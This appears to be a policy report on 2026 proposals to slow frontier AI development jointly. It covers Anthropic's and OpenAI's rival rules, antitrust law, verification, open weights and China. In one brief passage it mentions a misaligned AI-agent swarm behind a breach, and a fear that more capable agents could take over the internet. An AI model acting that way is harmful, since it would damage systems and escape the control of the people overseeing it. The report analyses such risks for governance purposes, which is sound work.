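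Sam Altman has given a similar reason for slowing development itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, he said developers might have to pace themselves to leave "enough time for society to harden". A two-week delay would help a bank that was about to install a fix, but it would do little for a hospital that updates its systems once a year.

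The benefit also depends on what the developer does with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". He called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

Restraint can also alert governments and rivals to a danger, as the restricted release of Mythos did for the White House and OpenAI's July disclosure did for Anthropic. The alert came from the disclosures, and a company could have reported the same facts without stopping anything. But a pause that sets the company back makes its warning more believable, since a company that only wanted attention could get it with less sacrifice.

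Changed norms are the hardest benefit to measure. Amodei describes one way they might spread through hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves some caution. He also says the effect is stronger for the leading company, so a developer that gives up its lead may lose some of its power to set an example.

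In mid-September the norm was still mostly talk. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed pacing, but nobody had said which future model would be released later because of it. Anthropic identified such a model at the end of November.

If that example helps to produce a law, the law will probably affect the pace much more than the delay itself does. Amodei proposes that Congress make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone it by two to three days.

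## Why do rival developers ask to be slowed together, and what stands in the way?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, but a limit that binds every leading developer leaves their order roughly unchanged. This is the main reason competitors spent the second half of 2026 asking for common limits while they continued to race. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal. Both would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing certain levels of capability, but they differ on what to limit and when. Antitrust law is one obstacle, which Congress could remove with a single law. It would be much harder to check what Chinese developers do inside their laboratories, or to persuade them to slow down at all.

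### From "we cannot stop alone" to "stop us all"

Each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, illustrates this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but it gave no laboratory a reason to think the others would pause, and none did.

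In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and it said that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. In game theory terms, Anthropic was describing itself as a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if the others do, and it gives up nothing by making this offer until somebody accepts.

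The claim that no developer can stop alone supports slowing all of them together only if racing is dangerous enough for developers to prefer a joint slowdown, and each can tell whether the others are keeping to it. But a leader that cared only about staying ahead could also ask for a joint slowdown, because it would stop followers from overtaking it. Support from followers is therefore better evidence of real concern about the danger than support from the leader.

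### What the July statement asked for

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

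The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement contains no speed, threshold or date, and names no institution that would decide when to use the tools. This made it easier to sign, because someone who doubts a slowdown will ever be necessary may still want the option. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

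Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so the statement was not a revolt by staff against their employers.

### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to enforce a deal with them.

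By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had changed his mind. Besides the faster progress since the summer, Amodei cited the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that extra time had become more useful. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, whereas researchers can now study these problems directly. He proposed three steps:

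1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

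Amodei kept much of his January argument about China, but he now treated the competition as a limit on how long a slowdown could last rather than a reason not to attempt one. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

That limit is tight. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, but most of the estimates of the American lead are between two and eight months. Even he wrote in his November essay that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. By his reasoning, then, the first two steps can't provide the time he wants. He would need an agreement with China, or export controls that make the lead much longer.

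Within nine hours of the essay's publication, three rivals had backed it. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has proposed a standards body of his own, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's support is the most interesting because his company was trying to catch up. He had signed the open letter of 2023 but had not joined the industry-wide calls for a slowdown. None of the three committed to a particular speed, so the endorsements required little of them.

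According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented from the plan, and officials in Washington soon called it a hoax. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause that week "because the Chinese won't pause".

On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. President Trump responded eight days later with a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns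 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but even a binding version would not limit how fast the companies could move.

### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay contains an early outline of a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

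- **Risk assessments.** A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
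- **Pacing.** A company may not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government block a release. The November outline adds a power over training, which matters more for the pace of research. Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also thinks that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In June he had asked for "surgical" preemption, limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers, so he now wants to leave the states more power even over frontier safety.

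OpenAI's statement, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, is shorter and more general. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

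| | Amodei's outline | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How fast AI improves AI, and capability that outruns safety | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Most concrete rule | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Who checks | Government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
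| What happens after a failed test | The tester can block release or training | Not specified |

A speed limit alone would let developers build a model of any ability, however dangerous, provided they took long enough. If there were only a capability limit, they could race to the threshold but would then have to stop until they could show adequate safeguards. That might turn the race into a contest to solve safety problems first, which would be a great improvement, or into a contest to persuade whoever judges the evidence.

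Both companies accept that they need to measure progress together. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki had published the company's own scores the week before. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and the text has *N* fragments, then

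perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computing to measure, and unlike most benchmark scores, it is not capped at 100%. For a fair comparison, all the companies would need to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into fragments.

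The bigger problem is that perplexity can miss dangerous improvements. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's scores on tests of building cyberattacks without changing the base model, so the base model's perplexity would have stayed the same. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore need separate tests of dangerous abilities alongside it.

Amodei credited OpenAI with the idea, according to Parekh. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models improve but still disagreed about how to measure that rate and when to slow down.

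### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, without hearing any justification, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement of this kind.

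Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

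The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the problem was under control. The scheme has four versions, which carry different legal risks according to Felstead's analysis.

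| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| One auditor tests every developer's models, and all pause if one fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back the others |
| The law requires the tests and the pauses | Mostly disappears |

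Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

On 18 September, without waiting for a formal pact, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written in his essay that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, but they don't claim that the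 safety concerns are fake.

The case looks difficult for the plaintiffs in one respect, because the companies had endorsed a direction but had not publicly agreed on any speed, and they kept releasing models. But the plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, and even a weak lawsuit for that much money can discourage companies from talking to each other.

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring companies to wait, since a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Until Congress acts, an article in Lawfare suggests a protected space for safety work, modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also announce that they would judge genuine safety research under the rule of reason. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks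 companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. This is most plausible for shared tests and incident reports, which don't delay anyone's product.

An exemption for a slowdown itself has powerful opponents. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry's power agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They have reason to be suspicious. Companies that may lawfully agree to delay a model because it is dangerous could use the same meetings to delay one because it is expensive.

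### How could anyone verify a slowdown?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would like to pace themselves may fail to do so because each can race in secret. A rival can see when a company releases a model but not when its researchers start using it, and Amodei's speed limit applies to this internal use.

The main answer so far is embedded evaluators, who could inspect records of which models researchers used and for what. But the companies still control the evaluators' access and can redact their reports. A law could give evaluators permanent access and let them report confidentially to a regulator. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets better than publication, and the companies could no longer dismiss an evaluator who found something awkward.

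Chips are easier to watch than research. Frontier training takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A limit on computing power would also slow progress considerably. In older figures, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while better methods added the equivalent of another threefold increase. If growth in computing power stopped and methods kept improving at the same rate, overall progress would fall to a little over 40% of its earlier pace.

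That estimate is less reliable now that AI does much of the research. Faster research improves methods faster, so progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a tight limit would slow that too. Counting chips would probably reveal that a company had secretly trained a much larger model, but it would not reveal that a company had broken the waiting rule by letting a finished model write its researchers' code.

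### What would count as too fast?

To write a waiting period into law, a legislator would have to define a "significantly more capable" model. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into many small ones. Comparing every new model with the last one that completed its wait would prevent this, because the small improvements would add up.

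Defining what counts as using a model to improve the next one is harder. During Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, staff may still use a new model for safety and security work. This exception is sensible because the wait is meant to make the model safer, but much of this work also improves capabilities. Using a model to find errors in training code, for example, makes training both safer and more effective. A regulator would have to judge such cases one by one or forbid some useful safety work.

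Anthropic has adopted a 14-day limit on its own but would accept 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, if the law bound its competitors too. If the proposal is sincere, the difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a common rule could produce.

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is plausible if both sides slow down. But if AI accelerates its own development, a small difference in speed grows with each generation of models, and a country that slowed down alone could quickly fall behind.

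### Developers that do not join, and open weights

A pact among leading developers can slow the frontier only until the best outsider catches up, just as one developer's pause can slow it only until the closest rival does. If every leading American developer joined, the best outsiders would probably be Chinese, and the group's lead would be about three months by Raschka's December estimate. If Meta or another strong American company stayed out, the lead might be much shorter.

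Within the United States, a law can bind companies that would never sign a pact. It can also cover newcomers if it applies based on what a model can do or how much computing power the developer uses, rather than on a list of today's leading companies, which would soon be out of date.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. If the leading closed models improved more slowly while open ones kept improving at the same rate, the public would soon be able to download models close to the frontier, and defenders would lose much of the head start that a restricted release gives them.

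But many makers of open-weight models probably train them on the outputs of American models. If only one leading company withheld its models, these developers could switch to another's, so joint restraint may slow them more. Amodei's waiting period would not have this effect by itself, because it restricts a developer's internal use of a model but still lets the developer sell it.

Supporters of open models also object for a reason unrelated to speed. Open weights let universities, small companies and foreign governments use AI without the permission of a few American companies. A threshold that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would ban the most capable open models. That would be a serious loss, and lawmakers should not impose such a ban just because it makes a slowdown easier to manage. A narrower rule could apply only to models with specific dangerous abilities, and Moonshot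 has shown with Kimi K3.1 Pro that a developer can remove some of these abilities and stay competitive.

### Would China slow down too?

Bessent and many others in Washington are sure it would not. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. A Chinese developer several months behind also has an obvious reason to keep going while the leaders wait.

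Amodei's answer is to start with agreements that ask for less. ABC News describes his three levels:

1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

China would give up little at the first level, since it has no interest in helping terrorists make a pathogen. It already has part of what it would need for the second level, because services for the Chinese public have to pass a security review, though the review mostly covers political content. The speed limit would require Beijing to give up something valuable, and cheating on it would be the hardest to detect. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison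 is only partly reassuring, because satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had but can't show which model a researcher is using.

When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, but governments that report accidents to each other may come to agree on how serious the danger is. Such agreement could matter more than any treaty text, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down.

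Export controls could both help and hinder a joint slowdown. Amodei wants the United States to tighten them while it seeks China's cooperation. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more time to slow down alone, and China might agree to limits in return for relief. But Chinese leaders may well see a speed limit proposed by a country that is also denying them chips as a plan to keep them in second place. The United States may eventually have to choose between using the controls to win the race and using them to help end it.

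Other governments may also resist rules written without them. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a system designed by advanced economies and then presented to everyone else is unlikely to get the cooperation it needs. This problem is not urgent for the largest training runs, since so few countries can carry them out, but it will become urgent if capable models get cheaper to build.

Some kinds of pacing would still be possible if China refused to take part. Lifland estimated that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is within most estimates of the American lead. A year-long slowdown would exceed most of those estimates. So Bessent's objection is strong against a long pause but fairly weak against the limit Amodei has proposed.

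### Who would gain from a joint slowdown?

David Sacks responded to the September endorsements by writing that OpenAI and Anthropic should pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. The challenge was fair, since the companies had called for a slowdown without slowing down. OpenAI's 11-day pause that month and Anthropic's six-week delay in November met it in part. But the companies could lawfully slow down only by acting separately. If they had agreed on a common pace, as their own argument required, they would have given the plaintiffs in California much better evidence.

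Some critics on the left distrust the companies just as much but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that Anthropic should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Alex Bores, a New York legislator cited by Curi and colleagues, advises people to watch the lobbyists, because technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite.

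The suspicion that leading companies want protection from competitors is most convincing when they ask for an antitrust exemption, which would let them set the pace among themselves. It is less convincing for Amodei's outline, which would let outsiders stop Anthropic's training, let states add stricter rules and still let victims sue. A common limit would still help whichever company was ahead when it began. Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier, so that other companies could catch up.

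Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the companies are asking for far too little. He wants the government to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz. Some people inside the companies have given him arguments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Anyone who accepts that estimate would see a wait of 60 to 90 days as a very small precaution.

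Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but the company's head of alignment science doesn't yet see a plan for building it safely.

OpenAI's proposal could come close to what Sanders wants, at least on paper. If a developer may not pass a threshold until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient, the threshold is a ban for as long as nobody can show this. But Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read the same two principles in OpenAI's statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Both readings are possible because OpenAI has not said who would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.
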